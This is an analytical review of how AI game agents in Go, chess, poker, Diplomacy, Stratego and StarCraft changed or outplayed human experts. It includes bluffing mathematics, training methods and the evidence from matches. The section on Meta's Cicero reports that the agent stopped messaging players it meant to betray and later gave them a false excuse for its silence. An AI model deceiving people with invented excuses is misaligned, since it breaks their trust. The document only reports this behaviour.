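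Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement or merely came with it. The evidence that access to AI caused it is better. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) describe a natural experiment in South Korea, where some Go players were doing military service when a strong free program came out. Those players had no access to the program and didn't improve significantly, while players outside the army improved significantly. In another study they describe, the quality of play began to rise when the program was released in early 2017, and younger players gained more.

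### How much did Go openings change?

Players talk of a revolution in openings, but over four centuries of records the change looks modest. Beheim analyzed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and concentrated on the first two moves, which strongly influence what follows. To measure variety, he used the effective number of openings,

$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of games that begin with opening $i$. Four equally popular openings give $D = 4$, and if one of them takes nearly all the games, $D$ falls towards 1. The full record contains 256 different openings, but eight of them cover 90% of games and the effective number is only about 11.

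The variety of Go openings rose moderately after AlphaGo. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, and then the yearly rate of change fell back to its earlier level. No new family of openings appeared. A much greater upheaval came in the 1930s, when young Japanese professionals abandoned openings that had been standard for generations. Most of their experiments later fell out of use.

The measure compares each year with the one before, so its fall after 2018 means that play had stopped changing quickly, not that professionals had gone back to their old openings. The first two moves also come too early to show most corner patterns, where Silver reports the largest changes. But Beheim found the same spike and decline in moves three to five, and a map of openings to a depth of 50 moves showed no new clusters. He concludes that human and machine play have converged, with programs improving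 many sequences within families that people had already found.

This fits the finding in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* that, over three centuries of games, human moves increasingly matched those chosen by a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Most of that period came before computers could play Go, so people were already moving toward the program's choices unaided. Matches then became steeply more frequent from 2017, when such a program became public.

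### Imitation without understanding

A professional can play a program's move without knowing why it works. Fanatical Futurist's *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (2026) describes players who train to reproduce AI moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasoning. Lee Sedol, quoted in smatovic's forum thread *Article* (2026), compares this to copying from an answer key and says it is no longer art.

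Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choice on more than 37% of his moves. This popular statistic doesn't establish that professionals are copying AI, because two strong players will often agree when one move is plainly best. Only a rise above the rate before AlphaGo would point to imitation. About 40% of all the professional moves in Shin and colleagues' data matched KataGo, and most of the years in that data came before AlphaGo. The two figures may cover different parts of the game, so they aren't directly comparable.

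After a series against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo said that copying AI moves had led him into heavy fighting and easy losses, and that building positions in his own style mattered more, according to Live in the Future. A move that starts a complicated fight may be best for a program that can calculate the fight to the end, but a person who can't may win more often with a slightly worse move that leads to a simpler position. This is one player's account of games against a machine, and copied moves could still work well against people who understand them no better than he does.

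To use a new move well, a player must also know how to continue after it. If a player lacks that knowledge, only an unfamiliar reply from the opponent will expose the gap. The most useful of the tests that Shin and colleagues ran therefore looked at how players responded to departures from the computer's line. Those responses improved on average, so professionals as a group have learned more than the moves themselves, though many players could still be copying moves they can't follow up.

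### What was unusual in AlphaZero's chess

Chess players had been studying with superhuman computers for more than a decade when AlphaZero appeared in 2017, so its strength alone was less of a shock than AlphaGo's. Its style attracted more attention. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* describes several differences from the way grandmasters play:

- **Material:** AlphaZero gives up pawns and pieces more readily in return for space and active pieces.
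- **The edges of the board:** It likes to advance the pawns on the outer files, which beginners learn to leave alone while they fight for the centre.
- **The king:** It sometimes leaves its king in the middle or pushes away the pawns that shelter it.
- **Switching sides:** It moves its attack from one side of the board to the other, where a person would usually keep going on the side where the pieces already stand.
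- **Patience:** It will take a slow win over a quick one, since its training gave no bonus for finishing early.

Some of these differences reflect different goals. AlphaZero learned by playing itself and selects moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly. A grandmaster playing another person may choose a slightly worse move because it sets difficult problems, or may simplify a winning position when short of time and energy. In those cases the human choice isn't a mistake, and the player could score fewer points by adopting the program's move.

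The program also has much in common with human players. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that researchers can read many familiar human concepts from the network's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. It seems to differ from people most in how much weight it gives each concept in a particular position.

### Did elite chess players adopt it?

Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called AlphaZero his hero in 2019 and said it had made him a very different player. Bilalić and colleagues describe how he began to favour activity over material and to sacrifice for long-term advantages. From July 2018 to October 2020 he went 125 elite games without a loss, with 42 wins and 83 draws.

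It is doubtful that the new style made Carlsen or anyone else more accurate. The same researchers compared 11.6 million moves from games played between 1985 and 2021 with Stockfish's choices. Half the moves were by each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 seniors, and half were by their opponents. The top players' accuracy improved gradually, with no jump after AlphaZero. The juniors' accuracy jumped around 1999, when personal computers and the internet had become widely available. Carlsen's accuracy in his unbeaten years was among his best but below his peak in 2012 and 2013.

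Bilalić and colleagues think that chess players had less left to learn than Go players. Before AlphaGo, the strongest Go program had an Elo rating of about 2,000, while the best human player had a rating of nearly 4,000, so players could learn far more from a new superhuman program than from earlier ones. In chess, the best programs were already about 200 points above the best human players.

The study would also miss some kinds of adoption. It leaves out the first ten moves of every game, where players could most easily use ideas prepared from AlphaZero. A new plan that is only as good as the old one would not raise accuracy, even if opponents find it much harder to play against. The period after AlphaZero is also short, and its last two years include the pandemic, when many elite players competed from home and accuracy fell.

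Carlsen's case is therefore good evidence that a leading player adopted ideas from the program, although it rests mostly on statements by him and by chess analysts. The evidence that these ideas improved elite chess as a whole is much weaker than the corresponding evidence for Go.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People who study AlphaZero's games tend to notice what they already have words for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to avoid this by searching the network itself. They define a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity that helps to explain why it prefers one plan to another. Their search had four steps:

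1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength chose different moves. These should involve ideas that the program learned late.
2. For each position, they compared the continuation that the tree search preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a direction that separated them.
3. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions with the concept, and trained it on examples. If it didn't improve on new examples, they discarded the concept. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
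4. They checked whether activity from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the direction better than activity from human games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

In the second step, the direction $v$ solves

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activity $t$ moves into the preferred and rejected lines. The first part keeps $v$ simple by setting as many of its entries as possible to zero. (As written, a $v$ of all zeros would satisfy the condition, so the working version presumably requires a minimum difference.)

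Only about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The fourth step is a sensible but indirect test of novelty. It measures human games through AlphaZero's network, so it can miss something that grandmasters know but the network represents poorly.

In one of the resulting puzzles, the obvious move puts a bishop on a good square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, provoking a pawn move by Black, and then retreats it to the obvious square. The position looks almost the same, but the pawn move has weakened Black's king. In one line, White can therefore give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, continue developing calmly and have the better position. The same sacrifice loses without the pawn move. The grandmaster who saw the puzzle already knew the old idea of provoking a weakness, but using it to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice was new.

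The four players, who are thanked by name in the preprint, were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
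|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The overall share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept (standard error 0.12) statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes that fit the breakdown can't produce one below about 0.32, unless the researchers calculated it in some other way. At that minimum, the average gain would be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still encouraging but much less certain.

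The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept. Four grandmasters are too few to represent even elite players, and the fourth improved by only one puzzle. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. In the final round, some players wrote down AlphaZero's move as a possibility but chose another, which counted as a failure. Kramnik was already familiar with AlphaZero's style because he had worked on it with DeepMind.

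A more serious problem is that the players may have learned a general lesson, which is to look for the move that seems wrong in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but point out that elite players search for surprising moves anyway. A control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions between the two tests could settle the question. Schut and colleagues made a similar comparison when they taught the early version of AlphaZero, which improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games than when trained on examples of the concept.

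## What did agents discover in poker, Diplomacy and Stratego?

Unlike a strong chess move, a bluff stops working if the opponent sees it coming, because they will call. Poker players hide their cards, Stratego players hide the identity of their pieces, and Diplomacy players write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Opponents can exploit a predictable player in all three games, so a good strategy has to specify how often to make each play.

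### How often should a player bluff?

Suppose two poker players have reached the last round of betting with $P$ in the pot. One player's hand is certain either to win or to lose, and only that player knows which. This player bets $B$, and the opponent can call or fold. If a share $f$ of such bets are bluffs, calling wins $P+B$ against a bluff and loses $B$ otherwise, so a call earns on average

$$f(P+B) - (1-f)B$$

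If bluffs are too common, the opponent can profit by always calling. If they are too rare, the opponent can always fold and never pay off a strong hand. At equilibrium a call earns exactly zero, which gives

$$f = \frac{B}{P+2B}$$

The opponent must also call often enough to stop bluffs from making a profit. A bluff wins $P$ if the opponent folds and loses $B$ if the opponent calls, so it breaks even when the opponent calls with probability $P/(P+B)$.

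| Size of bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often the opponent calls | Bettor's average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 25% | 67% | 0.40 pots |
| The pot | 33% | 50% | 0.45 pots |
| 2 times the pot | 40% | 33% | 0.50 pots |
| 10 times the pot | 48% | 9% | 0.57 pots |
| 20 times the pot | 49% | 5% | 0.59 pots |

The last column assumes that the bettor has the winning hand 30% of the time, which would be worth 0.30 pots without any betting. A huge bet earns the most here, and nearly half of such bets should be bluffs.

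Huge bets also make errors more expensive. If a player who bets the pot bluffs ten percentage points too often, the opponent gains an average of 0.3 pots per call. With a bet of ten times the pot, the same error gives the opponent an average of 2.1 pots per call. This may be why very large bets had a bad reputation.

Real poker is more complicated because the opponent may hold the better hand and more betting may follow. So very large bets are best when the opponent is unlikely to have the strongest possible hand.

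The calculation also suggests that we can tell whether an agent plays close to equilibrium or relies on its opponents' habits by seeing what happens when the opponents adjust. Profit from exploiting a habit should then shrink, as in the dynamite game, whereas an equilibrium bettor in a two-player game loses nothing even if the opponent learns exactly how often the bettor bluffs.

### How Libratus played poker

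A poker program can't look ahead from the current position as a chess program does. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows why with a coin game. The first player secretly sees how a coin landed and can sell it, which earns $0.50 for heads and costs $0.50 for tails. If the first player keeps it, the second player guesses how it landed and wins $1 if right or loses $1 if wrong.

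The second player should guess tails 75% of the time, because a first player with tails wants to avoid the bad sale price. If the two sale prices are swapped, the second player should guess heads 75% of the time. The coin and the stakes of the guess are the same in both versions, so a program that looked ahead only from the guess would miss the difference.

Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed at Carnegie Mellon University, dealt with this in three parts:

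1. Before the match, it solved a simplified version of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em with fewer bet sizes. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that it used this solution as a lookup table for the first half of the game.
2. Later in a hand, it solved a more detailed version of the rest of the game in real time, including the opponent's actual bet. It also took account of what the opponent could have earned by playing differently earlier.
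3. As the match went on, it looked at the bet sizes its opponents chose, found gaps in its own strategy and filled them.

The first part uses Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimization, according to the survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021). The program plays against itself and, for each decision, keeps a running total of how much better each alternative would have done. It plays the alternatives with the largest totals more often. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium.

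Dharna and colleagues describe Libratus as based on a neural network, which seems to be a mistake. None of its three parts needs one, and its developers describe precomputed strategies and real-time solving. Libratus still counts as a learned agent because its strategy came from self-play.

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that Libratus played 120,000 hands against four top specialists in two-player poker in January 2017. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, or about 17,600 big blinds in total. A player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand, about five times as fast as the professionals lost.

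The professionals also had unusually good information. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Brown said they received a log each evening of every hand the program had held, so they could check which of its bets had been bluffs. In a normal match, they would have seen only the minority of hands that reach a showdown.

This is good evidence that Libratus played close to equilibrium and didn't depend on surprise. Carnegie Mellon University contrasts Libratus's third part with the more usual approach of exploiting an opponent's mistakes, which leaves a program open to exploitation if the opponent changes strategy. But Libratus was repairing its own strategy during the match, so it may have closed some of the gaps the professionals found before they could profit from them.

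### Overbets and what professionals adopted

Brown says that with $100 in the pot, people would usually bet between $25 and $100, or $150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. A professional with the second-best possible hand might then take five minutes to decide whether to call.

The exact bet sizes are uncertain. A transcript of a question session with Sandholm and Brown (2017) gives the program's range as 0.1 to 20 times the pot, but a $10,000 bet into a $100 pot is 100 times the pot. Brown may have been speaking loosely, or the range may have applied only to some situations. The difference barely affects the theory, since the right share of bluffs in the simple calculation is 48.8% at 20 times the pot and 49.8% at 100 times.

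The evidence that professionals then adopted overbets is Brown's recollection, not hand records. He also says all professionals now train with poker programs, so many players may have learned to overbet from their own software rather than from Libratus.

Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus (2019) extended this style of betting to six-player no-limit hold'em and also beat professionals. An exact equilibrium strategy guarantees a result against every opponent in the two-player game, but not with more players, because two players can hurt a third without intending to. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, who built the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus, note that self-play has nevertheless worked well in six-player poker because the game is so adversarial. The evidence for Pluribus's strategy is therefore its success against the people it played.

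### Diplodocus and the problem of other people

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. A unit can support the moves of other units, including those of other countries, so players need allies. In the version without messages, often called Gunboat Diplomacy, they can communicate only through their orders.

Self-play alone works badly in seven-player Diplomacy. Meta's earlier agent DORA, which learned without human games, was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the seven-player game it did poorly with anyone except copies of itself. It had learned conventions for cooperating that people don't use.

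Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept Diplodocus closer to human conventions. They gave each simulated player the goal of maximizing

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\Vert\, \tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected score, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies, and $\tau_i$ is a policy that imitates human games. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far player $i$'s policy departs from $\tau_i$, and $\lambda_i$ sets the penalty for departing.

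Suppose people choose a familiar order 90% of the time and an odd one 10% of the time, and the odd one would raise the average score by two percentage points. If the other players' policies stay fixed, a player with $\lambda = 0.1$ would choose the odd order 12% of the time. That rises to 45% with $\lambda = 0.01$ and to almost 100% with $\lambda = 0.0001$.

Diplodocus calculates its moves as if the players had a range of $\lambda$ values, some of which produce play close to that of humans. After the first turn, it chooses its own orders with $\lambda = 0.0001$. The human games therefore affect its predictions of other players much more than they limit its own play, which explains how an agent built around human data can still play in ways that people avoid.

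In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one agent and six humans, all anonymous. Four agents played 50 games each. The average score in a game is one-seventh, or 14.3%.

| Agent | What it trained against | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | A range of players, kept closer to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | A range of players, from human-like to nearly unconstrained | 26% | 3 |
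| BRBot | Imitations of human players | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Itself, without human games | 13% | 32 |

These averages support a claim that Diplodocus plays at an expert level. However, their standard errors are three or four percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results don't conclusively put Diplodocus above the best people. One person averaged 25% over 13 games, and another 22% over 57. The organizers paid participants by the hour to discourage collusion, which may also have given them less reason to try their hardest.

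### A naval Germany and an abandoned England

Markus Zijlstra, the Diplomacy expert whom Dharna and colleagues interviewed, describes several of Diplodocus's unusual plans. In one, the agent played Germany, which traditionally relies on armies, but built fleets early and attacked Scandinavia. Fleets are little use for defending Germany, so the plan could fail badly if France attacked from the west. But most players controlling France left Germany alone because its fleets didn't look like a threat to them.

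In one game as England, Diplodocus abandoned its entire homeland and could no longer build new units. It took more defensible areas elsewhere, recaptured the homeland later and finished in a very strong position. In another game, it played Italy and moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres in Austria, which is normally an act of war. It then supported his units with orders that served only to signal friendship. After he began to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, Diplodocus attacked.

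Zijlstra has adopted part of this. When he is under attack, he now puts more effort into taking safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia and less into defending his home centres. He also looks for early alliances that give him access to those areas. He says this helped him match the agent's results for much of one tournament. But he still refuses to play the all-or-nothing naval opening in full as Germany.

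Other experts disagreed about how sound this style is. Bakhtin and colleagues asked three of them to judge games without knowing which agent was which. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very strong. The third called it very weak, partly because it gave up its own position for doubtful adventures, as when its English units were in Portugal while Germany held Edinburgh. This seems very similar to the abandoned homeland that impressed Zijlstra. But the three experts reviewed different games, so they may have seen the same habit succeed in some and fail in others.

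### Is a higher average better play?

Whether a risk is worth taking in Diplomacy depends partly on how the organizers score a draw. In Bakhtin and colleagues' tournament, a player with $C_i$ centres scored

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

Suppose a player can either finish with 8 centres for certain or take an even chance of 16 or none. Two rivals share the remaining centres equally. The safe choice scores $64/402$, or 16%. The gamble scores $256/418$, or 61%, half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 31%. Both choices yield 8 centres on average, but the gamble nearly doubles the average score.

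Another common system divides a draw equally among the survivors, so the safe choice scores 33% and the gamble averages 17%. A player used to that system could reasonably see Diplodocus's risk-taking as a blunder.

Under the rules of Bakhtin and colleagues' tournament, a higher average score therefore means better play over many games, though not always for someone who needs a solid result in the next one. One of the three experts similarly judged that Diplodocus-Low's gambles were generally right in single games but too reckless for tournament play. He suspected that the agent could not avoid this because it was playing for the score of each game.

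Diplodocus was partly responding to a model of how people play, so it is neither an equilibrium player in the poker sense nor a pure exploiter of human mistakes. The naval opening in particular depends on French players staying away. Bakhtin and colleagues kept everyone anonymous so that people wouldn't gang up on the agent, but this also made it harder for human players to study the agent. A better test would be to tell strong players about the opening, let them play France repeatedly, and see how much Germany's average falls.

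### Cicero's silences

Meta's other 2022 agent, Cicero, played the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. It finished in the top 10% of an online league, but its creator described it as human-level and not clearly better than the best specialists, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026).

Meta's researchers designed Cicero so that its messages would match its plans. Zijlstra, who helped with its development, says that when Cicero planned to betray a player, it often stopped writing to them. Every honest message it generated would have given the plan away, and a separate filter rejected messages that would hurt its position. If it still needed that player afterwards, it sometimes began the next round by apologizing for not seeing their message in time. People often accepted this and kept cooperating, as long as Cicero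 didn't use the excuse repeatedly.

The silence was a by-product of the filter, and the excuse probably came from human games, where people who had been quiet often said the same thing. The evidence that Cicero found a new strategic idea is therefore weaker than the evidence that Diplodocus did. The excuse also works only if people believe it, so it stops working when overused.

### From DeepNash to Ataraxos in Stratego

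In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the other's Flag. When one piece attacks another, both players see what the pieces are, and the higher rank usually wins. A player can therefore bluff by advancing a weak piece as if it were strong.

Stratego has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements of pieces, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold'em. The methods behind the best poker programs need more computation as the number of hidden possibilities grows, so they don't work for Stratego. DeepMind (2022) therefore trained its agent DeepNash by self-play, without tree search. DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon and reached an all-time top-three ranking there.

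*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that DeepNash's results on Gravon overstated its strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by the time DeepNash played there, and its opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy that they could study. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

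Ataraxos, a program described in *Nature* in October 2026, learned Stratego from 163 million self-play games. One network arranges the pieces and another chooses moves. A penalty that keeps the policies varied starts strong and gradually weakens during training. When the researchers weakened it too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then settled into predictable play that was often easy to exploit.

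After this training, a third network learned to guess the hidden pieces. It works from the visible board and a record of what each piece has done, such as which enemy pieces it has chased or run away from. During a game, Ataraxos chooses each move in four steps:

1. It uses the third network to generate likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. It tries its possible moves on these imagined boards and plays each one on to a depth of 40 moves, using its own move network for both sides.
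3. It raises the probability of moves that lead to good positions, with a penalty for departing too far from the trained policy.
4. It picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

This search improved the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218 in the researchers' tests. With cruder guesses about the hidden pieces, based on an opponent who arranges and moves them at random, the rating was 2,148. Learned guesses seem to account for more than half of the gain, though the margins of error overlap. Removing the penalty for departing from the trained policy lowered the rating to 1,733, far below play without any search, because the search then chose moves that beat the program's own network but failed against other opponents.

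Training cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training, which used about 5.5 billion games, would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

### Twenty games against Pim Niemeijer

In July 2025, the program Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer had three weeks for the match, knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and earned an extra $100 for each win. If the games were independent and the players evenly matched, the program's chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would have been about 1 in 3,900. At that year's world championship, it won 38 demonstration games and lost 2.

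The match was a better test of a fixed strategy than Libratus's, because nobody repaired Ataraxos between games. Ataraxos's training also suggests that it approximates equilibrium play. It had never seen a human game, so its network for guessing hidden pieces couldn't have learned the habits that give human players away.

Results in Barrage Stratego, a faster variant with eight pieces per side, support this. Niemeijer first played 50 games against a version of the agent without search, losing 26, winning 21 and drawing 3. He then played the version with search, which arranged its pieces the same way. Although he had experience of its style by then, he did worse, losing 31 games, winning 14 and drawing 5.

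Sokota and colleagues didn't measure how much Ataraxos would lose to the best possible counter-strategy, and even a great player has limited time to find a weakness in 20 games. An opponent trained specifically to beat Ataraxos would be a harder test.

### How its bluffing differs from people's

The paper bases its comparison with human bluffing on players' observations, not measurements. The players said Ataraxos uses some common bluffs less often than people do, but also makes bluffs that people consider far too risky. Its movements reveal less about its pieces, and it more often puts strong pieces near the front. It also more often puts the Flag in a back corner, which people think is hard to defend.

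According to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026), Gabriele Farina, one of the developers, told MIT News that a person may become alarmed when their most valuable piece is exposed, while the program doesn't overreact and so gives away less. Players also said that the program seemed uncannily lucky. An opponent can naturally seem that way when it takes gambles that look reckless but help it on average, but that doesn't show that any particular gamble was sound.

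The researchers found that the Stratego agent surrounds its Flag with Bombs in about two-thirds of its setups, but they give no comparable figure for human players. They have published records of all 20 games against Niemeijer, so someone could count the bluffs and compare them with those in games between top players.

It's too early to know how much of this style experts will adopt. Players may be able to copy the program's less predictable setups without calculating as it does. They may be slower to copy its stalling and pestering when behind, which some of them consider rude.

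## In real-time games, how much of an agent's edge is strategy and how much is speed?

Players take turns in chess, poker and Stratego, but in a real-time game both sides act whenever they can, so a player with a worse plan can win by acting faster. The best-documented case is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the war game StarCraft II.

Each StarCraft player starts with a base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, new buildings and an army. A player loses when all their buildings are gone. Players choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, and see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings.

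### How a program can gain without a better plan

Professional StarCraft players make hundreds of actions per minute. A program can make far more and react sooner. It also never misclicks, because it sends commands straight to the game, whereas a person pulling three damaged units out of a dense crowd has to click on each one.

Direct access to the game's data helps too. Some StarCraft units are cloaked, and people can spot them only by a faint shimmer on the screen. The first public version of AlphaStar received their type and position as data. In one game, it began building units that detect cloaked enemies the instant its opponent's cloaked Dark Templars came into range (Irpan, 2019). That version could also watch the whole map at once, except where its units couldn't see. A person sees one screen and a small overview map, and has to spend time moving the view.

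These advantages change which plans are good. Under Lanchester's law, which helps explain the success of Eurisko's fleet, an army's strength rises in proportion to the effectiveness of each unit. Suppose an army of fast, fragile units has a strength of 200 and an equally expensive army of slow, heavy units has 300. If exact control makes each fast unit 60% more effective, the fast army's strength rises to 320 and it becomes the right one to build, but only for a player who can control the units that well. This is why nobody can split an agent's edge into shares for speed and strategy that simply add up.

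### AlphaStar's league

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained the final version of AlphaStar to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the main agents sometimes earned extra reward for following a build order (the sequence of first buildings and units) from a human game. A penalty also kept all the agents from drifting too far from human play.

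The agents needed this help because StarCraft is hard to explore. An agent that fights well with ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft, and random changes almost never produce the thousands of actions needed to build aircraft and use them well. In a simplified test, an agent trained without human data reached an Elo rating of 149, compared with 418 for the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent and 1,540 for an agent trained with full use of human data. AlphaStar's strategies therefore depend much more on human play than AlphaZero's do.

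StarCraft also has many strategies that beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. To stop the agents from chasing each other round the circle, the researchers trained 12 of them together for 44 days in what they called a league:

- Three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat everybody. They played 35% of their games against the latest main agents and most of the rest against saved copies of past players.
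- Three main exploiters played against the main agents and looked for their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

The exploiters didn't have to be good all-round players. After a main exploiter joined the league with a strategy that worked, it restarted training from the imitation-trained network.

When a main agent played past opponents, it met the difficult ones more often. If $p_B$ is the share of games it wins against opponent $B$, it faced $B$ with probability

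$$\frac{(1-p_B)^k}{\sum_C (1-p_C)^k}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates and $k$ sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With $k = 2$ and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it would play them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of games. An average over all opponents would hardly register a rare strategy that beats the agent, but this rule brings it up again and again.

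In the simplified test, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues also counted circles of three players in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million circles included an exploiter, while about 200 contained only main agents.

### The matches shown in January 2019

An earlier version of AlphaStar, trained for up to 14 days, played two professionals in December 2018. It could play only Protoss, on one map. It beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who normally plays Zerg rather than Protoss, 5–0, and then beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's ten best Protoss players, by the same score.

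DeepMind reported in its results announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), that the program averaged about 280 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa. AlphaStar's average delay between seeing and acting was 350 milliseconds. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

Average action rates are a poor guide because a few seconds of fighting can decide a game. The program's limit was 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, with lower limits over longer periods. That allowed 50 actions in five seconds, and the agent could use all 50 in one second, a rate of 3,000 per minute. Irpan reports that viewers saw bursts of 900 and 1,500 actions per minute.

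For a fairer comparison, Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, went through recordings of the five games against MaNa and 15 tournament games between professionals. He separated actions in combat from the rest:

| Peak over five seconds | Actions per minute |
|---|---|
| Professionals, outside combat | 550–600 |
| Professionals, usual range in combat | 200–350 |
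| Professionals, highest he could be confident of in combat | 400–450 |
| AlphaStar, lowest peak in any win over MaNa | just under 500 |

Human players act fastest when little is at stake. In the second game, MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute while switching between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar peaked at 495 during the battle that probably won it the game, and its actions were precise.

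Korzekwa thinks AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he found this harder to establish than many critics assumed. He had to judge by eye which actions belonged to combat, and he isn't an expert player. But the gap in speed is large enough to undermine DeepMind's conclusion.

Aleksi Pietikäinen, whose critique Boing Boing summarizes, suggested that the limits were so loose because the program had copied people's habit of clicking far more than they need to. In his account, DeepMind had to allow enough actions for useless clicks as well as useful ones, and the agent could then use all of them for fighting. This is plausible for the early version, but training on human games doesn't always require such loose limits, since DeepMind later trained AlphaStar that way again with a much lower limit.

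Speed alone wasn't enough either. Vinyals and colleagues point out that earlier StarCraft programs made tens of thousands of actions per minute and still couldn't beat strong amateurs. AlphaStar was good at choosing when to attack and when to retreat, and those programs weren't. It may have needed both that skill and its speed to beat MaNa.

For a live game in January, DeepMind trained a new version that had to move its view around the map as a person does. MaNa beat it, partly by repeatedly threatening its base with troops from a flying transport, which kept drawing its army back. The loss doesn't show how much the restricted view mattered, because this version had trained for only seven days. According to Korzekwa, agents with that much training had lost 94% of their games against the agents that beat MaNa.

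### The Grandmaster version

DeepMind then tightened the conditions, with advice from TLO and other professionals:

| | Matches against TLO and MaNa | Online games in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | Everything its units could see | One screen at a time, plus the overview map |
| Speed limit | 50 actions in 5 seconds | 22 actions in 5 seconds |
| Races | Protoss only | All three |
| Maps | One | Four |

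The new limit comes to 264 actions per minute. In its October post, also called *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind explains that the game's meter can count one of the agent's actions as up to three, and that moving the view uses an action. The agent also had to decide in advance when to look at the game next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to notice unexpected events.

The conditions still weren't identical, because AlphaStar received lists of units instead of a picture and could select any group of units directly. TLO wrote that its control was excellent but no longer seemed superhuman, and that it didn't always catch everything when he attacked in several places. He knew the program well, but he was also on the team and co-wrote the paper.

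The final version played 30 games with each race on the public European server, under anonymous accounts. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three, and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players. Its ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg.

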